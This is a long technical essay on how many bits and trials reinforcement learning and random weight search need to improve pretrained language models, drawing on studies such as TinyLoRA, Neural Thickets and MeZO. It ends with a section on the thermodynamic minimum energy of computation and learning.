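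They tested this by restricting how much a model could change. Their method, TinyLoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is a combination of fixed random patterns, and training adjusts only how much of each pattern to add. Layers can share these amounts, so the entire update can consist of 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 26 bytes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, and tested it on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

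| Training | Numbers adjusted | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 13 | 83% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 120 | 84% |
| RL | 13 | 91% |
| RL | 120 | 95% |

The rewards supplied far more information than the update could hold. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes through the data, so it received up to 90,000 bits from 90,000 attempts. The update consists of thirteen 16-bit numbers, which hold 208 bits. Anyone who already has the base model and the random patterns therefore needs at most 208 bits to reproduce the improvement. Finding the update by blind search could still be hard because there are 2^208 possible settings, though the number of tries would depend on how many of the settings near a base model work.

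The 15-point improvement depends partly on how one measures the starting point. In runs with a different training setup, Morris and colleagues report that the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers, a gain of 3.6 points. The harder tests in those runs are more convincing. Averaged over GSM8K and five harder mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, and to 55.2% when every weight could be trained. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement from training every weight.

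Qwen models may also have seen similar problems during pretraining, so a small update might only help them recall what they had memorized. Llama models, which come from a different developer, responded less. They barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already contains the required knowledge and that the update changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They tested only mathematics.

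An update that is short to write down can still be hard to find. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used RL to train a teacher with a much larger update, then trained a student with a TinyLoRA update to match the teacher's probabilities on each token the student wrote. With the same number of training steps, students earned rewards about 10% higher on mathematics than models that learned the tiny update directly by RL. The tiny update could represent the better solution in both cases, but training was better at finding it with a signal on every token.

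RL also works poorly when the base model is weak. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models with 70 to 500 million weights and found sizable gains only in those that started with a perplexity below about 20. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, did not improve in any of the subject areas. A model that can't yet write fluently would have to learn to do so from rewards, and that takes far more bits than rewards can supply.

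### The coverage lower bound

If a few hundred bits are enough to describe the improvement, most of the computation must go into finding attempts that succeed. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a lower bound on that computation. In its framework, a learner can obtain responses only by drawing them from the base model or from any version of it with different settings of d adjustable weights. Each draw also reveals the response's features, a list of d numbers that determines how those weights affect its probability. The learner must request a response's score separately, so the framework counts draws and scores separately.

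The learner aims to come close to the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the divergence from the base model. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and a small β lets them move a long way. The best policy's probability for each response is the base model's probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

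The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio between the probability that this best policy gives a response and the probability that the base model gives it. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the base model produces the rewarded response once in a million draws. With β = 0.072, the best policy produces it about half the time, so C is about 500,000. If rewards run from 0 to Rmax, C cannot exceed exp(Rmax/β).

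Foster and colleagues summarize their result as a minimum number of draws on the order of min{C, exp(Rmax/β)}. The formal theorem, for rewards that differ by at most 1, is somewhat weaker. It states that a learner that works on every problem with coverage up to C must either have at least an eighth of all possible responses scored or make on the order of

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

draws. The middle term has half the exponent of the summary version. With β = 0.072 and at least 2,700 adjustable weights, the theorem guarantees only about 1,000 draws, up to a constant factor, where the summary suggests 500,000. The number still grows exponentially as β shrinks.

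In the proof, there is one good response, and the learner doesn't know which it is. The learner could sample from the base model until the good response appears, which takes about C draws. Or it could adjust the weights to make that response more likely, but this works only if the weights point almost exactly in a hidden direction. When the dimension d is large, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to the hidden one, so trying directions one after another takes a number of draws exponential in d. The learner gets no hint that a direction is nearly right until the good response appears.

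By contrast, an earlier method called XPO needs only on the order of d²/ε² scored responses to get within ε of the best policy, however poor the coverage is. A good policy can therefore take many draws to find even when a few scores are enough to identify it. This is the same gap as the one between log2(1/p) bits and 1/p trials.

### Matching the bound

Foster and colleagues also give a method, SpannerSampling, that comes close to the lower bound. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests scores only when the two responses differ in a way that the pairs scored so far don't cover. It therefore scores only a small set of pairs, whose size depends on the number of features, not the number of draws. The method then fits a formula that predicts reward from the features. Next, it draws responses from the base model, accepting each with a probability that rises with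 its predicted reward, until it accepts one. In this step it ignores predictions about features it has too little data on. It has the accepted response scored, refits the formula and repeats.

The number of draws is proportional to C times the square of the number of scores, times some further factors. It therefore matches the lower bound only up to a polynomial, and the extra factors can be large. The final policy also needs up to about C draws from the base model for each response it gives. Ordinary RL changes the weights so that the model gives good responses directly, and needs the search only during training.

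Some extra sampling of this kind seems unavoidable in the worst case. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can't be efficient in both computation and the number of scores it requests if it only requests scores for responses drawn directly from models in the adjustable family. The proof assumes that certain logical problems take exponential time even for methods that make random choices. The result rules out an efficient version of XPO, for example.

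Exploring one token at a time can make the search much shorter. Suppose a good response has 30 tokens and the best policy gives each of them twice the probability that the base model does. The ratio is 2^30, or about a billion, for the whole response, but only 2 for each token. A learner that can go back to a partial response and try different continuations can work with the smaller ratio. Foster and colleagues prove this for a method that learns the last step first and works backward, provided the best policy can be built from adjustable weights at every step. Silva's problems show the same difference between finding 30 fields one at a time and getting all 30 right at once. The other factors in this method's bound are much worse than those in SpannerSampling's, and Foster and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

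The theory describes a model in which training changes only the last layer, so the features stay fixed. There is some evidence that RL on large models behaves roughly like this, but real training changes every layer, and new features could make a hidden response easier to find. The bound is also for the hardest problem with a given coverage. Its construction has a single prompt, so the learner has no easier problems to practice on and can get text only from the model. A developer who adds a few worked examples to the training data can raise the probability of a good response without making the C draws.

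### Long chains of reasoning

Whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on how many tokens the model may write. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) defines the relative budget as the token limit divided by the average number of tokens the base model needs to reach its first correct solution.

In one version of the theory, a solution requires several insights that arrive at random times. With five insights, a model succeeds in 0.4% of attempts if the time limit is a fifth of its average solution time, 56% if the limit equals the average, and 87% if it is one and a half times the average. RL with a tight limit therefore has very few successes to learn from. With a generous limit, nearly every attempt succeeds, and each round of training improves the model less.

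Wachi and colleagues trained two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on mathematics problems with different token limits. Accuracy was negligible when the limit was far below the average number of tokens needed for a solution, rose sharply as the limit approached that average, and leveled off at about 1.5 times the average. They recommend a limit of 1.5 to 2 times the average, or 6,000 to 8,000 tokens for a model that needs 4,000 on average. Their theory uses a reward that is higher for earlier solutions, and they leave the plain pass/fail reward as an open problem. They also exclude problems that the base model never solves.

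Long solutions are also harder to learn because the reward doesn't show which steps were right. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies a model that already has a set of skills and must learn which one to use at each of S steps. It defines the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step as the chance of final success if the model uses the skill there, divided by the chance if it doesn't. Training makes the skill more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

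Suppose each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by λ. The ratio for the right skill is then 1/λ, so with λ = 0.5, choosing the right skill at any step doubles the chance of success compared with choosing a wrong one. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the number of updates in such cases grows only about as S². For the parity of an unknown set of d bits, a single correct step barely raises the chance of success. If the model starts by choosing at random, the ratio exceeds 1 by only 1/2^(d−1), which is about one in 537 million for 30 bits, and training can take exponential time.

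The encouraging half of this result is about the number of updates, not the number of attempts. Before each update, the model retries every problem until it succeeds. If it starts with an even chance of choosing the right skill at each step and λ is 0.5, its chance of success over S steps is 0.75^S. A success then takes an average of about 5,600 attempts at 30 steps and about 3 trillion at 100 steps. A clear advantage at each step moves learning in the right direction, but the first successes can still be exponentially rare.

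A poor base model can even lead training to a worse policy. In one of their examples, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two digits. The answer 1, 1 is always correct, while 2, 2 is correct only for the first prompt. If the model initially writes 1 with probability p0 at each position, starting with 1 succeeds with probability p0 and starting with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p0)/2. When p0 is below one third, starting with 2 succeeds more often. Training then settles on 2, 2 and stays at 50% accuracy, although always writing 1, 1 would reach 100%.

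### The price of verification

When a program only accepts or rejects whole answers, each rejection rules out just one answer. *Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) shows that if all k-bit answers are equally likely to be correct, a learner that makes at most n verifications and then one final guess succeeds with a probability of at most (n + 1)/2^k. To be certain of success, it needs 2^k − 1 verifications, or 1,048,575 for 20 bits.

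Related problems can supply the missing information. Each well-chosen bit about the answer halves the number of possibilities. With ten such bits, the learner needs 1,023 verifications instead of about a million, and with all 20 it needs none. So 1,023 verifications are worth only ten bits. By the same formula, the first verification is worth one bit and each later one is worth less, although Yueksel remarks that an exact verification is worth more than one bit because the learner can submit an accepted answer at once.

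Yueksel proves that if the verifier makes no mistakes and the supply of related problems is fixed, a learner with a strict limit on its requests loses nothing by doing all the related problems before it attempts the target. This gives a precise reason for teaching easy problems first. If the verifier does make mistakes, alternating between the related problems and the target can be much better.

A learner may also fail to use the information it has. Yueksel trained small transformers from scratch on problems where each related answer was the parity of some hidden bits. With five hidden bits, the transformers used all the information the related answers gave about the target. They used 84% of it with six bits, 49% with seven, 14% with eight and none with eleven. With eight, they would have needed about 21 guesses per problem, compared with 1.8 for a learner that used the same answers fully.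 These percentages don't carry over to language models, which are much larger and pretrained.

A model can also practice in stages. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, and three rounds of practice on easier problems each make success on it 100 times more likely. If the model solves about 1% of the practice problems at the start of each round, it needs only about a hundred attempts per success. Foster and colleagues' bound doesn't rule this out, because the hidden response in it has no easier versions to practice on. A real problem may not have them either, and if it does, somebody has to find or generate them.

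### New abilities or existing ones

Many researchers think that RL mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. One of the main pieces of evidence is a 2025 experiment by Yang Yue and colleagues, which Barzilai and colleagues summarize. A problem counted as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. Models trained by RL did better than their base models when k was small, but often did worse when k was large.

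This can happen if training concentrates on some solutions and drops others. For example, a base model might solve two problems in 5% and 2% of attempts, and RL might change these rates to 95% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt would rise from 3.5% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only one.

Other evidence supports this view. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. It also describes a study that recovered much of the gain from RL without any training, by making the response begin with a short cue such as "Alright". The 26-byte update fits this view too, since 208 bits can hold little new knowledge. The parity experiment by Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues also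 fits, because the models could already do the working and RL taught them to show it every time.

Zhu and colleagues argue instead that RL gives models new capabilities that carry over to new problems. They use a theorem that says a model's accuracy on new problems is, with high probability, at least its accuracy on the training problems minus a penalty of roughly the square root of C ln 2/(2m). Here C is the size of the compressed update in bits and m is the number of training problems. With 456,285 problems and an update of 5,000 bits, the penalty is about 6 percentage points. For a model with 4 billion weights, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

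That is good evidence that the models had not only memorized their training problems. It is weaker evidence that they gained new abilities, because they were compared with the base model on single attempts, and single-attempt accuracy also rises if training makes existing solutions more frequent. Learning the answer format that some tasks required also raises the score. The guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

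Barzilai and colleagues also cite experiments in which RL taught models to combine skills they had learned in pretraining. It is unclear how far RL can teach them entirely new skills. A new combination can be a new ability in the ordinary sense, as when someone who knows the rules of algebra finds a proof. RL doesn't need human examples if it can get enough useful rewards. AlphaZero used none, but it played against itself, so its opponents were always at its own level and its chance of winning stayed far from zero.

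Part of the disagreement comes from treating an ability as something a base model either has or lacks. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, so with enough attempts it would write almost any proof. If a correct proof comes up once in 20 attempts, it is reasonable to say that RL elicits an ability the model already had. If it comes up once in 10^15 attempts, nobody could realistically get it by sampling from the base model, and training that makes it routine has, for practical purposes, added an ability. Experiments with a few hundred or a few thousand attempts can't distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero.

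The evidence so far suggests that RL mostly amplifies solutions the base model already finds at a measurable rate, and reaches rarer ones through intermediate steps that are themselves rewarded. If so, the computation RL needs depends mainly on the success rate at the start of each stage. Pretraining can raise that rate by supplying several bits per token, so the two kinds of training are hard to rank by bits alone. With a pass/fail reward, a model gets almost a full bit from each attempt when its success rate is near 50%, but far less when too little pretraining makes it fail nearly every time.

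## Random search in the weights of a pretrained model

Random search adds noise to a pretrained model's weights and tests whether the result does better at a task. Reinforcement learning instead samples the model's answers and uses the rewards to adjust its weights. The estimate of one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M suggests that drawing a language model's weights from scratch is hopeless. But Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that small random changes to a large pretrained model often improve it.

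### Solution density near pretrained weights

Gan and Isola add a normally distributed random number to every weight. Its standard deviation σ determines how far the new model lies from the original. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where θ stands for the original weights, ε for the noise, s for the score on a task and m for the required gain. This is the p of blind search, with a quality threshold that depends on the original model's score.

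They measured this density at σ = 0.001 for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using 500 random perturbations per model. On GSM8K, a grade-school math test, the share of perturbations that matched or beat the original model rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. The density also grew with model size when they required a gain of 5%.

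| Model and task | Density p | Expected draws (1/p) | log2(1/p), in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, GSM8K | probably below 0.6% | more than 167 | more than 7.4 |
| 0.5 billion weights, Countdown | 8% | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| 32 billion weights, Countdown | 60% | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| 32 billion weights, GSM8K | 64% | 1.6 | 0.64 |

The first row uses the fact that if all 500 draws fail, p is below 0.6% with 95% confidence.

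A perturbation with no effect would count as a success in these figures at least half the time, because ties count as successes and the scores are noisy. The 64% therefore mainly shows that noise of this size seldom damages a large model. Small models may also just tolerate less noise. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that with σ = 0.0003, the best of 30 perturbations beat the original even for the model with 0.5 billion weights.

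Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and found that a perturbation that helped with one task often hurt another. The rankings for different tasks also became less correlated as models grew. A high density of helpful perturbations for each task therefore doesn't make a generally better model easy to find. If one perturbation in ten improved each task and these improvements were independent, only one in ten million would improve all seven.

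### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It draws 5,000 perturbations, scores each on 200 training questions and keeps the best 50. All 50 models then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. The draws are independent, so 200 processors working in parallel completed a run of 2,000 draws in 3.2 minutes.

Anyone with the original model and the random number generator can reproduce the best perturbation from its position in the list, which takes 12.3 bits to specify. Identifying all 50 takes about 400 bits.

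They compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, and with evolution strategies, which repeatedly move the weights toward the perturbations that score well. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the accuracies were:

| Method | Answers per question | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 10.0% | 79.8% | 58.6% | 38.5% |
| PPO | 1 | 35.3% | 83.1% | 64.1% | 44.7% |
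| GRPO | 1 | 32.6% | 83.2% | 64.6% | 49.7% |
| Evolution strategies | 1 | 55.6% | 85.8% | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| RandOpt | 50 | 58.4% | 87.1% | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Evolution strategies with voting | 50 | 61.9% | 87.9% | 67.7% | 39.8% |

Gan and Isola say they gave every method the same training compute, but the amounts appear to differ. Their formulas and listed settings imply that PPO used about half as much compute as RandOpt, and that GRPO used more than six times as much as RandOpt, unless GRPO's batch size already counts every response.

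The bigger imbalance is in the number of answers each method combines. RandOpt takes a vote among many models' answers, which requires 50 times as much computation per question as using a single model. Voting also helps the other methods. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, it raised PPO from 69% to about 79%. GRPO and evolution strategies also reached about 79% with voting, compared with 85% for RandOpt.

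Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* that RandOpt's accuracy with Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K falls from 76.4% to 67.9% if it keeps only its best model. PPO and GRPO reach about 72% with one answer, and the original model reaches 69.1% by voting over several of its own answers. Most of RandOpt's advantage in this case therefore comes from combining models. Gan and Isola recovered most of that advantage in a single model by training the original on the ensemble's answers. This gave 74.9% accuracy and added only about 2% to the training compute, but it uses gradient descent.

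Some of the gain also comes from better formatting. Gan and Isola graded 1,319 GSM8K answers strictly, counting a correct number in the wrong place as an error. RandOpt scored 86.7% with Qwen2.5-3B. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from problems the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 came from problems it had answered wrongly. Formatting thus accounted for about 60% of the improvement. GRPO's gains also came largely from formatting.

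### Selecting for luck

When 5,000 candidates are scored on 200 questions, some will also score well by luck. If every candidate had a true accuracy of 70% and they erred independently, the best would score about 82%. Perturbed copies of one model make many of the same errors, so the effect is smaller, but Cendra and colleagues observed it clearly. They ranked 200 candidates by their score on the selection questions. Near the top of the ranking, that score rose from 80% to 88%, while accuracy on the test questions stayed at about 68%.

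Their own method is Bayesian optimization, which uses the scores so far to predict where good candidates lie. They limited the search to 64 random directions in weight space plus the step size. With 200 evaluations, its best single model matched or beat the best of 1,000 random draws in most tests. On MATH-500, however, it got higher selection scores than random search but scored below the original model on the test. A more efficient search can't help if no better model is nearby, and it also finds candidates that score well by chance faster.

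One run with Qwen2.5-3B found a model that scored 34% on Countdown, while the average over ten runs was 20%. Later runs never found that region of the weights, even with the same 64 directions, so some good models near the pretrained weights are evidently still rare.

### Behaviors that random search misses

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the search on 18 models with a stricter threshold. They drew 300 perturbations at each of several noise sizes, kept the 20 that scored best on 32 questions, and tested those 20 on 64 new questions. They counted a perturbed model as an expert if it still wrote fluently and gained at least ten percentage points.

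On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the 20 finalists qualified, or about 4 of the 300 draws. At least 1.3% of draws were therefore experts, which is at most 75 draws per expert, or 6.2 bits. For Qwen2.5-3B, 87% of the finalists qualified, so at least one draw in 17 produced an expert. With only 64 test questions, some finalists will have qualified by luck.

Density did not grow steadily with model size here, even though the team adjusted the noise for each model. The share of finalists that qualified was 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 12% for Qwen3.6-27B. But a model that already answers more than 90% of the questions correctly can't gain ten points, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean that good solutions are rare near its weights.

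The search did much worse on nine other behaviors, such as answering in French, copying the input or applying a simple cipher, finding experts for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behavior. To explain the difference, Gröger and colleagues trained a shift for each behavior, which is a set of vectors, one per layer, added to the model's internal activity and kept the same for every input. They rescaled and rotated each shift to measure its working region, meaning how far it could change before losing half its effect. Random search found experts for 17% of the combinations in the quarter with the widest working regions and for none in the narrowest quarter. The three behaviors with the narrowest regions were answering in French, like a pirate and like a grumpy critic, and the search found no experts for them in any model.

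Training did find shifts that partly produced all three behaviors. A behavior can therefore be a small change away from the pretrained model and still be too rare for random search to find in a few hundred draws.

Gröger and colleagues' measurements support a weaker claim than the one they make, that random experts and trained shifts "arrive at the same state." The two changes to the model's internal activity have a typical cosine similarity of 0.23, where 1 would mean the same direction. The trained shift solved 1.36 times as many of the experts' newly solved problems as chance would predict.

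### Tuning billions of weights with scores alone

RandOpt never moves from its starting point. Methods that take many small steps can move further away, but according to worst-case theory, a search that uses only scores needs about d times as many queries as one that uses gradients, where d is the number of weights. That would make these methods impractical for a model with billions of weights.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning can be far easier than the worst case. Its method, MeZO, estimates the slope along a random direction from two scores, then adjusts the weights along that direction. It regenerates the direction from a random seed instead of storing it, so training takes no more memory than running the model.

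On OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it on 7 of 11 tasks. It used a twelfth of the memory but took 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 that ordinary fine-tuning took. If the slowdown had been a factor of d, the number of weights, MeZO would have needed 8 trillion steps. The method also worked on a model with 66 billion weights. The update to that model can be stored in less than 0.1 megabytes, because the seed and one number per step are enough to reconstruct it.

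In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies on models with up to 8 billion weights. In each round, they scored 30 perturbed copies of the model and moved its weights toward an average of the perturbations, counting those with better scores more. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with only millions of weights. On Countdown, accuracy rose by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO.

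The comparison with reinforcement learning depends heavily on the setup. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qiu and colleagues report 14.4% for evolution strategies and at most 0.5% for PPO and GRPO, and conclude that their method works on models too weak for reinforcement learning. Gan and Isola tested the same model on the same task and got 14.9% for evolution strategies, 14.8% for PPO and 13.0% for GRPO. With Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, GRPO reached about 50% in Qiu and colleagues' runs but gave no improvement in Gan and Isola's, where it scored 10%. These results are good evidence that searching with scores alone works, but they give little reason to think it beats well-tuned reinforcement learning.

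### Effective dimension

The usual explanation for these successes is that only a few directions in weight space matter for a given task. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that adjusting a few combinations of weights can work as well as adjusting every weight separately. Malladi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fewer than 200 were enough.

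Malladi and colleagues make the idea precise with the effective rank of the loss, which is the sum of its curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. Suppose ten directions have a curvature of 1 and a billion others have a curvature of 10^−8. The curvatures sum to 20 and the largest is 1, so the effective rank is only 20. They prove that MeZO's slowdown compared with gradient descent is proportional to the effective rank near the current weights and does not depend on d. But they assume this rank is small, because measuring it in a large model would take too much computation. They also find that MeZO works only with a prompt that makes the task resemble the text the model saw in pretraining.

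The same idea explains why blind search can succeed. If an improvement depends only on moving the right way in each of five directions, one random perturbation in 32 will produce it, however many weights the model has. Liang and colleagues tested this by drawing 240 perturbations for each of several Qwen2.5 models and calculating the average gain from the best of N perturbations. The gain leveled off when N reached about 30 to 40 for every model size from 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

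The leveling off is expected, because the best of N random draws nearly always improves more slowly as N grows. The useful evidence is that larger models did not need more draws, but it is indirect because Liang and colleagues did not measure the curvature. They also calculated the gains on the same questions they used to pick the best draws.

### What pretraining has already paid for

Without pretraining, RandOpt's accuracy stays near zero at every model size. Gan and Isola reproduced the contrast in small networks that predict the next point on a curve. None of 1,000 perturbations of an untrained network continued a straight line well, but some did after the network was pretrained on many kinds of curves. A network pretrained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, so there was nothing for perturbations to improve.

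Pretraining takes far more computation than the search that follows. For a model with 7 billion weights, RandOpt generates a million answers, which takes at most about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP if each has up to 1,024 tokens. Pretraining OLMo-2-7B, a model of that size, on 3.9 trillion tokens took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, over 10,000 times as much. Much of that pretraining may be unnecessary for any one task. Gröger and colleagues trained shifts on successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. On text classification, a shift raised the accuracy of the checkpoint pretrained on 9 billion tokens from 57% to 86%. On science questions, shifts did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had been pretrained on 105 billion tokens.

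Picking the best of 5,000 perturbations adds at most 12.3 bits of information, while a pretrained model with 7 billion weights may hold several billion bits. But those bits cover everything the model has learned, and nobody has measured how many of them GSM8K requires. We also can't infer from them how many random trials pretraining saved, because pretraining extracts them from text by gradient descent, not blind search. The measured density of successful perturbations gives only the amount of search that remains after pretraining, much as the coverage coefficient does for reinforcement learning.

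The models in the density measurements had been instruction-tuned, so part of the computation came from instruction tuning as well as pretraining. RandOpt also works without instruction tuning. On the base version of OLMo-3-7B, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 31% to 59%, while voting alone raised it to 36%.

The gains from sampling more perturbations shrink quickly. On Countdown, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of their number and then began to flatten. Gan and Isola suggest that larger improvements may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be too rare to find by guessing.

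## The energy cost of search and selection

Every trial in a search runs on a physical machine, and thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat that a machine releases when it erases information. For a large training run, this minimum is millions of times lower than the energy that current chips use. Almost all of the minimum comes from erasing intermediate results rather than from storing the finished weights.

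### Landauer's principle

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Erasing a memory releases heat because it reduces the number of states the memory could be in. A cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after a reset to 0 it has one. This lowers its entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which at temperature T means absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat.

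Resetting a cell already known to hold 0 need not release any heat. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for a computer that keeps only its output. The minimum heat is kT ln 2 × (H(input) − H(output)), where H is the entropy in bits. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Two random inputs have 2 bits of entropy and the output has 0.81, so the gate loses 1.19 bits and releases at least 3.4 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature.

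### Reversible computing

A computer that never erases anything avoids this minimum. If the AND gate keeps its inputs along with its output, no information is lost and the machine can undo the step. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way. The machine records everything it would otherwise erase, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation backward, which clears the record without erasing it.

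This takes about twice as many steps, plus enough memory for the record. A computation that would otherwise erase 10^27 bits would need about 125 trillion terabytes of memory.

Bennett later found a way to use less memory but more time. To advance by two segments of a computation, the machine runs the first, saves a checkpoint, runs the second, and then runs the first backward to clear the checkpoint, which makes three segment runs instead of two. When the machine applies this method at every scale, a computation of 2^n segments takes 3^n segment runs and n + 1 checkpoints. With about a million segments, the machine needs 21 checkpoints and 3,300 times as many segment runs.

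Reversible machines must also run slowly to keep heat low, because moving any physical part at a finite speed releases some heat. The heat per operation approaches zero only as the time per operation grows without limit. Current AI chips constantly erase information, so Landauer's minimum applies to them.

### A training run of 10^26 FLOP

Training a language model with a trillion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^26 FLOP, at 6 FLOP per weight for each token. If each FLOP erases ten bits, the minimum heat is 2.9 million joules, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours, which a one-kilowatt heater uses in 48 minutes.

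The run would use about 2.8 gigawatt-hours at 10^13 FLOP per joule, but training with 16-bit numbers is less efficient than that. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, reaches at most about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, and chips get near 10^13 only with less precise numbers. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) puts training at roughly 0.1 joules per token for a model with 671 billion weights. Such a model uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, which implies about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that rate, the run would use about 14 gigawatt-hours, or about 17 million times the minimum.

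| Part of the training run | Bits erased | Minimum heat |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the final weights, at 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^−8 joules |
| Erasing the training text once, at 17 bits per token | 2.6 × 10^14 | 7 × 10^−7 joules |
| Arithmetic, at ten bits per FLOP | 10^27 | 2.9 × 10^6 joules |

The minimum energy for the arithmetic is about 60 trillion times the minimum for storing the weights. Each weight changes many times during training, and each change takes a lot of arithmetic whose intermediate results the computer discards.

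The contrast is sharper in blind search, because each additional bit of optimization power doubles the number of trials. If a computer at Landauer's limit erases 1,000 bits per trial, a search for a 100-bit target takes at least a gigawatt-hour on average. A search for a 125-bit target takes about 34,000 terawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as the world generates in a year, while storing the 125-bit answer takes only 4 × 10^−19 joules. A reversible computer could avoid nearly all of the heat by undoing each failed test, but it would still have to perform about 2^125 tests.

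### The thermodynamics of learning

Landauer's principle concerns erasing. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, asked what it costs a physical system to learn. They modeled a neuron whose weights fluctuate with thermal noise while a learning rule pushes them toward useful values. The neuron has to learn random yes/no labels for a fixed set of inputs. They proved that

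information learned ≤ Σ (ΔS + ΔQ),

where the sum runs over the weights, ΔS is the change in a weight's entropy, and ΔQ is the heat it releases, in units where k and T equal 1. The information is what the neuron's predictions reveal about the correct labels. Learning one full bit therefore requires a total of at least ln 2, the same amount as in Landauer's principle.

Much of the heat comes from learning quickly. For a neuron with one weight and a learning strength of 1, a sudden push releases 0.5 units of heat. Spreading the push over ten times the weight's natural response time reduces this to 0.09, and over a hundred times to 0.01. ΔS is then much larger than the heat, because the weight's final value depends on a random label and so has become less predictable. Resetting the weight later, so that it can learn a new label, releases more heat.

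The bound holds for learning rules without feedback, whether the neuron sees all its examples together or one at a time. In large networks, the simple rule Goldt and Seifert tested never reached the bound, even with infinitely slow learning.

*Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (Goldt and Seifert, 2017) extended the result from memorizing random labels, which is not much of a skill, to predicting labels for new inputs. A fixed "teacher" network determines the correct labels, and each of the learner's weights must produce at least as much entropy as the information the learner's answer gives about the correct one. The paper proved this for a single weight and for very large networks. A network with a billion weights that always predicts correctly must therefore produce entropy equivalent to at least 2.9 × 10^−12 joules of heat. If it errs 10% of the time, it has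 learned only 0.53 bits per label, and the minimum is about half as large.

Tkachenko argues that this kind of energy use is the only one that slow operation can't remove. The analysis covers a physical network in which something like a spring ties each neuron to the value set by the previous layer. For every input, there is one state in which all the springs are relaxed. If the input changes slowly, the network follows that state and releases no heat. At the fastest useful speed, computing an output takes about kT of energy for each neuron in the widest layer, regardless of the number of weights.

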